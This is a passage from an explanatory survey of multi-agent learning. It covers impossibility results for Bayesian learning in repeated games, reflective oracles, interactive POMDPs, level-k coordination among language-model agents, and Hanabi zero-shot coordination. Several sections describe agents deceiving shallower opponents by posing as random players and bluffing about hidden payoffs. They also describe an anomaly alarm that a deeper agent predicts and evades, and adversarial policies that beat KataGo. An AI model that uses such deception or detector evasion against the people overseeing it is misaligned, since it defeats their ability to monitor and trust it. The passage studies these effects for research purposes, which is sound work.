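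### Why the grain is hard to supply

In many games, a player's best response to a broad set of possible opponents is a policy outside that set. Nachbar (1997) proved in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* that if players optimise against beliefs that are diverse in a certain sense, each will choose a policy that the other had ruled out.

Nachbar (1996), an earlier version of the paper, uses matching pennies as an example. Each player thinks the other always plays heads, always plays tails, or tosses a fair coin. None of these three policies is a best response to these beliefs, because a player who expects to learn what the opponent does should plan to act on it. One best response is to watch the opponent's first move and then keep playing the winning reply to that move.

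Suppose both players open with heads. Player 1, who wins if the coins match, keeps playing heads, while player 2 switches to tails for good. After two rounds, player 1 has seen a head and a tail, which only the coin-tosser could have produced among the opponents it considers possible. It is now certain that it faces a coin-tosser, against whom all moves are equally good, so it has no reason to stop playing heads. It loses every round after the first, although it could have guaranteed itself an average payoff of 0. Player 1 could just as rationally have started tossing a coin itself, and Nachbar says only that such failures can't be excluded, not that they are likely.

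The general argument is short. In matching pennies, every deterministic policy has some opponent that beats it in every round. A player who rationally adopts the policy must have been convinced that this opponent wouldn't turn up. Nachbar's diversity condition, called *neutrality*, requires that opponent to be among those the player can learn to predict. The condition applies to the set of policies that players are prepared for:

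- The set doesn't depend on the payoffs.
- It treats the two players, and their actions, alike.
- It includes trivial variants of its members, such as the same policy with two actions swapped.
- It doesn't shrink when a player gains new actions.
- For every randomising policy, it includes a deterministic one that picks among the same actions.

The theorem covers games where neither player has a weakly dominant strategy, provided the players are impatient enough. It holds at any level of patience for matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors and some other games. Adding the missing best response to the set doesn't help. Meulemans and colleagues explain that the other player's best response then changes too and may also fall outside the set.

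Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replies that players need to be able to learn only the optimal policies in the set. With this weaker requirement, learning is possible in many of the games Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games. That seems right, and it suggests that the obstacle is most serious in games where being predictable puts a player at a disadvantage.

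A theorem by Dean Foster and Peyton Young, first published in 2001, holds without any restriction on beliefs. *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2012) considers a game like matching pennies in which each payoff is shifted once, before play begins, by a small random amount known only to the player who receives that payoff. The players are perfectly rational, can be arbitrarily patient, and may use any learning rule based on observed actions. If the shifts are small enough, then with probability 1 at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play doesn't come close to equilibrium.

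The reason is easiest to see with players who care only about the current round. If both predict well, at least one must be randomising, since a player sure to choose heads would be predictable and the other would take advantage. But a rational player randomises only when both actions have exactly the same expected payoff. If player 2 expects heads with probability 0.127, its payoffs must make the two actions equal at exactly that probability. Each possible history of play leads to one definite prediction, so there are only countably many predictions, and randomly drawn payoffs make the actions equal at one of them with probability zero.

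This result depends on both exact rationality and private payoffs. A player who chooses by softmax randomises even when it prefers one action, and Fudenberg and Levine report that with such players, play in each round of matching pennies can converge to the mixed equilibrium. So a bounded reasoner can be easier to predict than a perfect one. Foster and Young point out that the players' average behaviour may look like equilibrium to an outside observer even though neither player can predict the other.

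### A shared oracle

After Kalai and Lehrer's paper, no one found a broad class of policies that contains its own best responses until 2016, when Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein presented one using an imaginary device called a *reflective oracle*. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) gives the full version.

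Two programs that predict each other by simulation never finish, because each simulates the other simulating it. A reflective oracle avoids this by answering questions of the form "does this program give this output with probability above $p$?", even about programs that consult the oracle themselves. If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether its own probability of outputting heads is above one half, then outputs tails if the answer is yes and heads if it is no. Any definite answer would be false. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs heads with probability exactly one half, so the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

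The class of policies that programs can compute with this oracle includes every ordinary computable policy. It also includes best responses to reasonable beliefs over the whole class, which gives each player its grain of truth. The construction avoids Nachbar's theorem because some randomising policies in the class have no deterministic counterpart there. It avoids Foster and Young's theorem for two reasons. Payoffs must be computable, which rules out shifting them by arbitrary real numbers, and the oracle's answers can be set so that two actions have exactly the same value.

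Wyeth and colleagues write that the 2016 paper did not fully formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's problem, because it concentrated on players who don't know what game they are in. Such players may think experiments too dangerous, so the 2016 paper used *Thompson sampling*, in which an agent draws one hypothesis at random from its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for some time, and then draws again. In the new paper, Wyeth and colleagues prove that Bayesian players in a known repeated game approach equilibrium, and that players who use Thompson sampling in any computable game become ever more likely to be playing a nearly best response.

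These proofs show what is possible in principle. The policies are only *limit-computable*, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, but nobody can tell when it has settled. The players must also all use the same oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues admit is hard to justify. COLA agents face a similar problem because their equations have more than one solution.

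### Agents that predict themselves

Unlike ordinary Bayesian players, the agents in Meulemans and colleagues' theory predict their own actions together with everyone else's. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what a similar agent will choose. Suppose that in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma it assigns probability $c$ to the other player making the same choice as it does. Cooperating is then worth $3c$ and defecting $5 - 4c$, so it cooperates if $c$ is above 5/7, or about 71 percent. Two exact copies would cooperate, although mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium.

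In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs about the whole world, including itself and how its behaviour correlates with that of others. Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents of this kind approach such an equilibrium if their beliefs contain a grain of truth. To meet this condition, they construct an idealised predictor that starts from all computable worlds, gives more weight to simpler ones and can reason about worlds containing agents that use the same predictor. They prove that this predictor, an alternative to the reflective oracle, exists.

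The beliefs about similarity are subjective, so they may be false. Meulemans and colleagues need further conditions to show that agents converge to an equilibrium based on their true similarities. A repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how a false belief could last. Two agents that cooperate every round see their choices match every time, as they would if each one's choice depended on the other's. An agent that never defects doesn't find out whether its partner would have cooperated anyway, in which case defecting would have given it a payoff of 5 instead of 3.

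## How deeper reasoners exploit shallower ones

The wrong models described so far arose by accident, but an opponent can also cause them on purpose. If it reasons one level deeper than the agent, it can work out what the agent will conclude from each move and pick moves that lead the agent into a mistake that benefits the opponent.

### Beliefs about an opponent's beliefs

*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) presents the *interactive POMDP*, a framework for this kind of reasoning. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent can't see the state. It gets noisy observations instead and keeps a *belief*, a probability for each possible state.

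In their example, an agent faces two doors, one hiding a prize and the other a tiger. Opening the prize door gives a reward of 10, opening the tiger door gives -100, and listening gives -1. When the agent listens, it hears a growl from the tiger's door 85 percent of the time and from the other door otherwise. On the last turn, opening a door is better than listening only if the agent is more than 90 percent sure where the tiger is. One growl from the left makes it 85 percent sure the tiger is there, and a second growl from the left makes it 97 percent sure.

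In a two-agent version, the tiger moves to a random door whenever either agent opens one. Suppose the first agent thought there was an even chance that the other would open the right-hand door this turn, and it hears a creak from there along with the second growl. Creaks are 90 percent accurate, so the other agent probably opened the door, which would make the first growl out of date. The first agent is now only 86 percent sure where the tiger is, and should not open a door.

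The "even chance" has to come from a model of the other agent, so an interactive POMDP makes that model part of the hidden state. The main kind of model is a *type*. It consists of the other agent's belief and its *frame*: its possible actions and observations, how it thinks the world works, what it wants, and how it weighs future rewards. After each turn the agent updates its belief as follows:

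1. For each type the other agent might be, it works out which action that type would have taken.
2. It predicts how the two agents' actions changed the physical state.
3. It works out what the other agent would have observed, and how that would have changed the other agent's belief.
4. It raises the probability of the combinations that best predicted its own observation.

If the agents see each other's actions and nothing else is hidden, this reduces to

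$$b'(\theta) \propto P(a\,|\,\theta)\, b(\theta),$$

where $b(\theta)$ is the probability of type $\theta$ before the other agent took action $a$, and $b'(\theta)$ is the probability afterwards.

The other agent's belief may be about the first agent's type, which contains a belief, and so on. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi stop this regress by defining agents in levels, starting from level 0. A level 0 agent treats everyone else as noise in the environment. A level 1 agent has beliefs about the physical state and level 0 models, a level 2 agent has beliefs about the physical state and models up to level 1, and so on. With $M$ models at each level, solving a level $l$ problem requires solving on the order of $M^l$ ordinary POMDPs. For example, a level 3 problem with ten models per level requires solving about 1,000.

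The framework assumes that agents can't read or rewrite each other's models directly. An agent can still influence another's model through what the other agent observes, which is enough to deceive it.

### No hypothesis for a deeper opponent

A level 2 agent chooses its moves partly for their effect on a level 1 agent's beliefs. The level 1 agent considers only level 0 opponents, which don't take its beliefs into account, so it can only choose the best fit among several wrong hypotheses. If it also considered level 2 opponents, it would become a level 3 agent, which couldn't account for level 4 opponents. To cover every possible opponent, an agent would have to model opponents that model it, including its model of them. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare this difficulty to the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether any given program will ever stop, which no program can solve in every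 case.

In *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) conclude that shallower agents are "doomed to be manipulated" by deeper ones. That seems too strong, because their argument shows only that a shallow agent can't represent a deeper opponent's reasoning, and it might still predict the opponent's behaviour. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi also allow an agent to model its opponent as something without beliefs or goals, such as a simple machine that moves between a few fixed states. An agent whose list of possible models included "generous at first, then stingy" could predict a deceiver that behaved this way without understanding it. But a deceiver that knows the list can look for behaviour that isn't on it.

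### Posing as a random player

Alon and colleagues simulated this kind of deception in two games. (They number the levels from −1, but the numbering here starts from 0.) The first is a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender offers a receiver a share of one unit of money, in steps of 0.1. If the receiver rejects the offer, both get nothing that round.

Of the three types of level 0 sender, one makes random offers, and the other two start near zero and raise their offer after each rejection until their own share would fall to a threshold of 0.1 or 0.5. Once the receiver accepts an offer, these two threshold senders repeat it. A level 1 receiver tries to infer which type it faces. It rejects a threshold sender's early offers to get higher ones later. A random sender doesn't respond to rejections, so the receiver accepts any offer from it.

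A level 2 sender therefore poses as a random sender by opening with a fairly high offer and then cutting its offers sharply. Suppose the opening offer is 0.5 and threshold senders choose by softmax with a precision of 10, the setting Alon and colleagues give for the receiver. A threshold sender would open with 0.5 about 0.4 percent of the time, and a random sender 9 percent of the time. If the receiver initially considers the three types equally likely, this one offer raises the probability it assigns to a random sender from 33 to 91 percent. The later cuts don't correct the mistake, because a threshold sender would have repeated an accepted offer, while a random sender is equally likely to make any offer.

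In all 12 rounds of the simulations, the receiver treated the sender as probably random. The sender kept 40 to 70 percent more than the receiver expected, depending on the sender's threshold.

### Bluffing about hidden payoffs

The second game is zero-sum. Chance picks one of two payoff tables, which stays in force for 12 rounds. The column player never learns which table it is, but the row player may. Both see each other's moves, but not their payoffs until the end. The numbers are the row player's gains and the column player's losses:

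| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Game 1, top row** | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| **Game 1, bottom row** | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| **Game 2, top row** | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| **Game 2, bottom row** | 0 | 4 | 2 |

An informed level 0 row player expects the columns to come up at random, so it plays top in game 1 and bottom in game 2. A level 1 column player that sees top therefore infers game 1 and plays middle, where it loses nothing.

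A level 2 row player in game 1 opens with bottom. The column player wrongly infers that they are playing game 2, plays left and loses 4. The gap between the two players' rewards averaged 7 points, close to the 8-point gap in a round where the deception fully works. A level 3 column player instead takes bottom as a sign of game 1 and plays right, so the row player loses 2.

Some bluffing works even against an opponent that fully understands it. Suppose the row player picks one row for the whole game, choosing the honest row with probability 3/4 and the other with probability 1/4. A column player that sees top then knows only that game 1 has probability 3/4. It loses an average of 3 if it plays left and 1 if it plays middle or right. With its private information, the row player can therefore win an average of at least 1 a round against any opponent. The deceiver wins the rest of its 4 because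 the column player doesn't consider that the row player might be bluffing.

### An alarm for behaviour that fits no model

Alon and colleagues gave the shallower agent an alarm, and call the result the ℵ-IPOMDP, after the Hebrew letter aleph. For every type on its list, the agent simulates how a game against that type would go and runs two checks each round:

- **Typical moves.** In the ultimatum game, the agent compresses the actual sequence of offers with gzip, a standard file-compression program, and sees whether it shrinks about as much as the simulated ones. A sender that keeps repeating a low offer produces a sequence that shrinks too much. In the zero-sum game, the agent compares how often each move occurs.
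- **Typical rewards.** The agent checks whether its total reward so far falls within the range that the simulations produce. It can't use this check in the zero-sum game, where the payoffs stay hidden.

The agent permanently rules out any type that fails either check. Once no types are left, it stops relying on its opponent model and switches to a defensive policy. In the zero-sum game, it plays the row with the highest worst-case payoff. In the ultimatum game, it rejects every further offer, which hurts both players.

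In the ultimatum game, the alarm can catch a pattern that Bayesian updating misses. A random sender is equally likely to make any particular series of eleven offers, so a series of low offers doesn't count against the random type. But the chance that a random sender would make eleven offers in a row of 0.2 or less is only about six in ten million.

In the zero-sum game, Alon and colleagues tested the alarm on a level 2 row player facing a level 3 column player. Without it, the row player lost 2 a round. With it, the row player detected that something was wrong and went back to the honest row, and both players then earned 0. The bluffing policy above would have done better still, guaranteeing the row player at least 1.

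The ultimatum results are harder to judge. In the settings that Alon and colleagues illustrate, the alarm lowered the ratio of the sender's total reward to the receiver's by more than 40 percent. But some settings cut the receiver's average reward by more than half compared with having no alarm. That average ranged from almost nothing to almost 0.5 a round, depending on the sender and on how strict the alarm was. Under most settings, the sender with the 0.5 threshold preferred no deal to the offers it would have had to make.

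False alarms also reduce the receiver's reward. A receiver that accepts everything from a truly random sender earns 6 on average over 12 rounds. If the alarm goes off by mistake after round 4, the receiver loses 4 of that. Small error rates also add up, because one failed check rules out a type permanently. If each round's checks had a 5 percent chance of wrongly ruling out the true type, independently of the other rounds, the true type would be ruled out in 46 percent of 12-round games. Alon and colleagues found that strict settings made the receiver reject truly random senders, and that no setting was best against every sender. They add that the alarm could also go off when an opponent is unusually generous or reasons less deeply than the agent expects.

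The paper also acknowledges that a deeper agent can predict exactly when the alarm will go off. In the simulations, the sender still posed as random, but it varied its offers more and gave away enough to pass the reward check. With some settings, it set off the alarm only once it was no longer worth making further acceptable offers. The alarm thus limited the profit from deception without making the sender honest. The threat of rejection deters only a sender that knows about it. A sender unaware of the threat would trigger the alarm by accident, and both players would lose out on the remaining rounds.

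### How much each further level gains

De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2014), in *Agent-Based Models for Higher-Order Theory of Mind*, ran simulations of agents trading with each other. Level-1 agents did better than agents that did not model others. Level-2 agents did better still, because they allowed for competing offers other agents might make. The gains shrank above level 2, and De Weerd and colleagues note that researchers see a similar pattern in people.

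One likely reason is that deeper agents have fewer opponents to exploit. In the cognitive hierarchy with $\tau = 1.5$, a level 2 player can exploit the third of players at level 1, but a level 4 player can exploit only the 13 percent at level 3. Each level also multiplies the computation required. But if most of the population moved up to level 3, level 4 would become worth the extra computation.

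### Teaching an opponent the wrong lesson

An opponent that knows roughly how a learner learns can also mislead it without deep reasoning. The computer scientist Tuomas Sandholm described this in 2007 as the "get taught and exploited" problem.

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors learner spends 100 rounds choosing at random while it counts its opponent's moves. After that it plays the best reply to the counts, which it keeps updating. The opponent plays rock for the first 100 rounds and breaks even on average, because the learner is playing at random. When the learner starts playing paper, the opponent switches to scissors and wins about 50 rounds in a row before the best reply to the counts changes. The winning streak lasts about half as long as the study period, so a longer study period would increase the learner's losses. A learner with a shorter memory would recover sooner, but an opponent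 could also mislead it again sooner.

In the ultimatum game, the false lesson cost the sender little more than one generous offer. M-FOS and ShapeLLM similarly manipulated their opponents, but through policy updates instead of beliefs. Learning to reason more deeply isn't a sure defence. Alon and colleagues point out that an opponent who knows how an agent learns can manipulate that process too, although this takes much more computation. A learner can at least limit the damage by restricting how much it risks on its model of the opponent.

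### Go programs that expect to play themselves

KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go, plays far better than any human. Before each move, it searches through possible continuations, using its own neural network to predict the opponent's replies. This method assumes that the opponent chooses moves the way KataGo does, which is correct in self-play, where KataGo trains, but can be wrong against anyone else.

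Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary against frozen copies of KataGo. The adversary's search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves, which gave it a much better model of its opponent than KataGo had of the adversary. Training took about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo, and the adversary won 97 percent of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting.

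The adversary loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its own chance of winning at above 99 percent, and the estimate often drops only one move before the capture. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games, then used the same strategy without a computer's help and won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

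Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences and trained new adversaries against each. "Search" in the table is a measure of how much the defended program looks ahead before each move:

| Defence | Search per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Adding positions from known attacks to self-play | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of alternately training attacker and defender | 65,536 | 42% |
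| Replacing the network with a different kind, a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The first two defences worked well against the attacks used in training, but not against new versions that a human could counter just as easily. They did make attacks harder. A second adversary trained against the program from the nine-round defence won 81 percent of games when the program searched 512 positions per move, but only 4 percent when it searched 4,096. The newest KataGo network tested, from May 2024, could still be beaten.

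In level-k terms, the adversary is one step above KataGo, because it learned to respond to a fixed player. But it doesn't seem to win by thinking further ahead. Wang and colleagues found that beyond a modest amount of search, giving the adversary more didn't help. Giving KataGo far more search, enough to take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, lowered the adversary's win rate only to 72 percent.

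Unfamiliar positions explain KataGo's losses better than its assumption about its opponent does. KataGo misjudges the ring positions, so predicting the adversary's next move correctly would not be enough to fix its evaluation. The first defence is strong evidence for this. It only added some ring positions to KataGo's training, without changing the assumption, and the original adversary then lost nearly every game.

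The assumption about the opponent may still be the underlying cause. In self-play, both sides choose moves that KataGo would choose, so the program rarely reaches positions it wouldn't steer towards, and its mistakes about them go uncorrected. These mistakes are much like the untested false beliefs in a self-confirming equilibrium. Tseng and colleagues also suspect self-play, since changing the type of network didn't remove the weakness. Giving KataGo's search an accurate model of the adversary while leaving its network unchanged would be a more direct test.

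### Can people believe that an opponent thinks further ahead?

Level-k models assume that players always believe others reason less deeply than they do. Halevy, Hoelzemann and Kneeland (2025), in *Magic Mirror on the Wall, Who Is the Smartest One of All?*, looked for people who don't fit this assumption. They had 235 students choose actions in several games and then state how much guaranteed money each game was worth to them.

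In one game, the opponent has an action that is best for them whatever the student does, so a student who trusts the opponent to be rational can count on exactly $12. In the other game, both players have four actions. A student who reasons level by level (a level-k reasoner) concludes that the opponent will use only two of them, and expects more than $12. A student who trusts the opponent to be rational but can't predict them any further has to allow for all four. If these seem equally likely, the student's best action pays only $9 on average. Level-k reasoners should therefore prefer the second game, while students who doubt they can predict the opponent may prefer the first.

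In 55 percent of the choices that Halevy and colleagues analysed, students valued the first game at least as highly as the second, and this rose to 64 percent when their answers showed confidence that the opponent was rational. Carelessness is unlikely to explain this. Each student faced two kinds of opponent, undergraduates and doctoral students in economics, and 72 percent fell on the same side of the comparison both times. Only about half would have done so if they had answered randomly.

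It is less clear that these students thought their opponents reasoned more deeply than they did. If that were the main reason, more of them should have preferred the predictable game when they faced doctoral students. But 12.5 percent shifted toward the predictable game and 16 percent shifted away from it. Many students may have been unsure what a rational opponent would do, however deeply that opponent reasoned.

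## How mismatched depths break coordination

The senders and bluffers who posed as someone else profited from the other side's mistakes. But when two players need to coordinate their choices, a wrong prediction can hurt both of them, even if neither means harm.

Chicken shows this in a single decision. Suppose level 0 swerves. Level 1 then goes straight, level 2 swerves, level 3 goes straight, and so on. When level 1 meets level 2, they pass safely, and level 1 gets +1 while level 2 gets −1. When two level 1 drivers meet, each expects the other to swerve, so they crash and get −10 each. Two level 2 drivers both swerve and get 0. Drivers crash only when both are at odd levels, so level 1 also crashes into level 3, while levels 0 and 3 pass safely.

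The level 1 driver's mistake is being too sure that the other driver will swerve. Going straight is the better choice only if the other driver swerves more than 90 percent of the time, so a level 1 driver who allowed for an 11 percent chance of meeting another level 1 driver would swerve.

The cognitive hierarchy model includes some of this doubt. With $\tau = 1.5$, a level 2 driver thinks that 60 percent of the others are at level 1 and will go straight, so it swerves. Every higher level also swerves, because it believes at least a third of the others are at level 1. Only level 1 drivers go straight, and 11 percent of random meetings end in a crash. If the same population followed strict level-k, all the odd levels would go straight and the crash rate would be 23 percent, compared with 1 percent in the mixed equilibrium.

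As in rock-paper-scissors, the results depend on what level 0 does. If level 0 picks at random, it swerves only half the time, so level 1 swerves and level 2 goes straight. Now two level 2 drivers crash when they meet.

### Language models at fixed depths

Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, tested mismatched levels with agents built on Llama-3.3-70B, an open language model from Meta. A level 0 agent simply picks an action that suits the current situation. Agents at levels 1 and 2 first have the model predict what a partner one level below them would do, and then pick an action that fits. Pairs of agents with a shared goal, and no way to talk, played three kinds of game:

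- **A matrix game.** For 15 rounds, each agent picks A or B. Both get 5 points if their choices differ and nothing if they match, so the maximum is 75. In one version each agent sees its partner's last choice, and in another it sees how often its partner has made each choice.
- **Two grid tasks.** The agents have to reach their own goals within 30 steps, without entering the same square or swapping places. In the second, narrower grid, one agent has to back away from its goal to let the other through.
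- **Overcooked.** The agents have 100 steps to cook and deliver an onion soup in a cramped kitchen.

The table gives averages over 30 runs. A range means that the result depended on which agent took which role.

| Levels | Matrix game, last choice shown (points) | Matrix game, counts shown (points) | Grid 1 (steps) | Grid 2 (steps) | Overcooked (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 11.7 | 30 | 30 | 100 |
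| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 23.4 | 30 | 96.4 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 12.3 | 29.7 | 30 | 83.5 |
| 0 and 2 | 0 | 16–22 | 28.2–30 | 29.9–30 | 95.0–99.1 |
| 0 and 1 | 75 | 75 | 6.0 | 7.1–8.1 | 43.8–44.2 |
| 1 and 2 | 75 | 75 | 5.9–6.1 | 7.1–7.9 | 48.9–51.0 |

Suppose both agents in the matrix game have just picked A. They succeed if one switches to B and the other stays. A level 0 agent sees that its partner picked A and switches, so two level 0 agents switch together and keep matching forever. A level 1 agent expects its partner to switch, so it stays, and two level 1 agents also fail forever. A level 2 agent expects its partner to stay, so it switches, as a level 0 agent does.

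In the version with counts, the failing pairs usually switched back and forth together until the counts were about even. The model's choice then became partly random, which occasionally allowed the pair to coordinate.

Mu and colleagues conclude that agents coordinate best when they are exactly one level apart. But the matrix game follows the same odd and even pattern as chicken. Because the experiment stops at level 2, its results fit both explanations: agents may need to be one level apart, or one may need to be at an odd level and the other at an even level. By their definitions, a level 3 agent would stay put, as level 1 does, and would score 75 with a level 0 partner three levels below it.

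### An agent that estimates its partner's level

The paper's remedy is an adaptive agent that considers three hypotheses, that its partner is at level 0, 1 or 2. Each starts with a weight $w_k$ of 1. In every round, the agent does the following:

1. It works out what a partner at each level would do.
2. It draws one hypothesis at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and picks an action that fits that prediction.
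3. It sees what the partner really did and updates each weight by $w_k \leftarrow w_k e^{-\ell_k}$, where $\ell_k$ is 1 if the hypothesis was wrong and 0 if it was right.

This is an old learning algorithm called Hedge. Each wrong prediction cuts a hypothesis's weight to 37 percent of what it was. With a level 1 partner in the matrix game, the agent has a one-in-three chance of drawing the right hypothesis in the first round. The chance rises to 58 percent after one failure and 79 percent after two. Once the two choices differ, all three hypotheses predict that the partner will repeat its choice, so the pair keeps succeeding. The agent should therefore fail in about one round on average and score about 70, and it scored 70.0. Partners at levels 0 and 2 both switch, so two of the three hypotheses are right from the start, and the agent scored about 73 with them.

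In Overcooked, the adaptive agent finished in 46 to 58 steps with partners at fixed levels, and in 51 with a copy of itself. In two games that Mu and colleagues describe in detail, the partner's moves gave no clue to its level until step 5, when both agents approached the pot. A level 0 partner stepped into the adaptive agent's path, while a level 1 partner waited.

Mu and colleagues also tried a simpler rule, which always follows the hypothesis with the fewest mistakes so far. It did slightly better with most fixed partners, but two copies of it scored 0 in the matrix game because they kept making the same wrong guesses and revising them in the same way. Two copies of the Hedge agent scored 68 because their random draws soon differ.

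That suggests that much of the benefit in the matrix game comes from randomness. An agent could toss a coin each round until its choice differs from its partner's, then repeat that choice. It would fail once on average and score about 70 with any of these partners or with a copy of itself, without modelling any of them. The Hedge agent barely improves on this score. Random choices would be harder to use in the grid tasks and Overcooked, because a random move can waste time or block the way, so those results are better evidence that estimating a partner's level is useful.

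The tasks also make the finding more likely. In a symmetric game, two identical agents see the same situation and do the same thing, so they fail when they need to do different things. Mu and colleagues began every matrix game from a failed round, because with random first moves about half the pairs would have succeeded by luck and kept succeeding. They also rearranged the Overcooked kitchen to be fully symmetric. In most real kitchens, one cook stands nearer the stove, and both can use that to decide who does what.

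Alignment mattered much less in a version of the matrix game with three actions, where any choice by the partner had two good replies. When agents saw only the last choice, mismatched pairs scored between 41 and 66, and aligned pairs, whose levels differ by one, scored between 47 and 74. Choosing at random would give 50. Among the aligned pairs, levels 1 and 2 did worst, probably because a level 1 agent has two equally good replies and a level 2 agent can't tell which one its partner will pick. The researchers also made the model's output more random in this test, so the results don't show how much of the change came from the extra action.

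The results are even less clear when partners don't reason in levels. Mu and colleagues compared several kinds of agent across a mix of Overcooked partners, including a simple planning program and an agent trained by standard reinforcement learning. The adaptive agent and the standard reinforcement learning agent both needed 49 steps on average. The adaptive agent mostly classified the planning program and the reinforcement learning partner as level 0 players.

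### Training for strangers in Hanabi

An agent that meets a partner only once may have no time to estimate the partner's level. Researchers on *zero-shot coordination* instead try to train agents that can coordinate from the first move with partners they have never met. The usual benchmark is Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. They give each other a limited number of hints about colours and numbers, and try to play the cards of each colour in order from 1 to 5. The maximum score is 25, and a team that makes three wrong plays gets 0.

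Self-play teams do well in Hanabi by inventing private codes. A small example from Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, shows why these codes fail with strangers. Two players choose at the same time and both receive the payoff in the table:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **B** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
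| **C** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A pair trained in self-play settles on A or B and earns 2. Neither choice has an advantage, so separately trained pairs differ in which one they learn. If half of the pairs choose A, players from different pairs earn 0 on average when matched together. Choosing C earns 1 with any partner.

Level-k reasoning can prevent private codes. If reasoning starts from a level 0 player who acts at random, that player's moves convey no information, so a level 1 player must rely on the rules of the game. In this game, A and B each earn 1/3 on average against a random partner and C earns 1, so a level 1 player chooses C. If every level had a unique best response, two laboratories that started from the same level 0 would reach the same policy without talking to each other.

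The problem starts at level 2, where all three actions earn 1 against a partner who always chooses C. One training run may pick A and another B, and the levels above will build on that arbitrary choice. But if the partner still chooses A and B with a small probability $x$ each, A earns only $1 - 2x$ and C is again the unique best response, so a little randomness in the lower level prevents the code from forming.

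Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, found the same effect in the full game. They trained five levels in two ways. In *sequential* training, each level trained for 24 hours against the finished level below. In *synchronous* training, all five levels trained at once for 24 hours, each against the current version of the level below. They repeated this five times from different random starting points and measured self-play and cross-play at level 5:

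| Level 5 agent's partner | Sequential | Synchronous |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 16.97 | 22.29 |
| Level 5 from another run | 17.17 | 22.14 |
| Level 4 from the same run | 22.77 | 23.47 |
| Level 4 from another run | 17.04 | 23.16 |
| A bot trained to imitate human players | 13.03 | 15.86 |

With sequential training, the level 5 agent did well only with the level 4 agent it had trained with. It lost almost 6 points with a level 5 partner, and as much with a level 4 agent from another run. Synchronous training reduced these losses to about 1.2 and 0.3 points, respectively, even though the levels still differed in depth.

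The sequential agent also lost its entire score in 0.4 percent of games with the familiar level 4 agent and in about 20 percent with the others, though the second figure varied greatly between runs. In more than 90 percent of these games, the agent had predicted a gain from the play that forfeited the score and a loss from the safe alternatives. It had learned one way to interpret its partner's hints, but the new partner used hints differently.

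Cui and colleagues attribute the improvement to the changing partner. Early in training every level acts almost at random, so a level 2 agent learns with many versions of level 1, from nearly random to fairly skilled, and can't rely on the habits of any single version. As evidence, they trained a model to infer hidden information from a level 1 player's moves. The model did worse when the moves came from many stages of training than from only the finished player, so the mixed moves revealed less of that information.

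The best version added an agent trained to respond to all the levels at once, with more weight on the top two. It scored 23.40 in self-play, 23.29 in cross-play and 16.59 with the imitation bot, the best result with that bot at the time. A hierarchy in which every level responded to all those below it did slightly worse than plain synchronous level-k, scoring 21.42 in cross-play. Its agents trained mostly with low-level partners that gave unreliable hints, so they learned to use hints less.

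### What has overtaken level-based training

If randomness produces the coordination, the levels may be unnecessary. Forkel and colleagues removed them and used ordinary self-play with a large bonus for *entropy*, a measure of how random the agent's choices are. They prove that with a large enough bonus, an idealised policy gradient learner reaches the same policy wherever it starts, and that this policy treats equivalent options alike. In the game with A, B and C, the bonus has to be somewhere between 1.0 and 1.2 times the entropy for the separately trained players to stop choosing between A and B. After training, the agent always takes its most probable action.

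This simple method set a record score of 24.43 for Hanabi cross-play. But in Yokai, another cooperative card game, a bonus large enough to make all the runs converge on the same policy produced a very poor one.

These scores come from agents that differ only in their random starting point, so they are only mildly unfamiliar to one another. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested whether differences in code would make coordination worse. They built 22 variants of another training method, Other-Play, and kept the 11 that played Yokai competently. Agents scored 4.89 with partners from the same variant and 4.85 with partners from other variants. This suggests that small differences in code do little harm, but all the agents used the same training method.

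Partners who play by human conventions are a much harder test. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, asked language models to write complete programs for playing cooperative games. Each model had two hours to write and test its program against itself, and the finished program then played without the model. In Hanabi they compared these programs with earlier methods, using bots trained on human games and Will-Hanabi, a bot that follows a set of conventions popular with human players:

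| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With bots trained on human games | With Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play with high entropy | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
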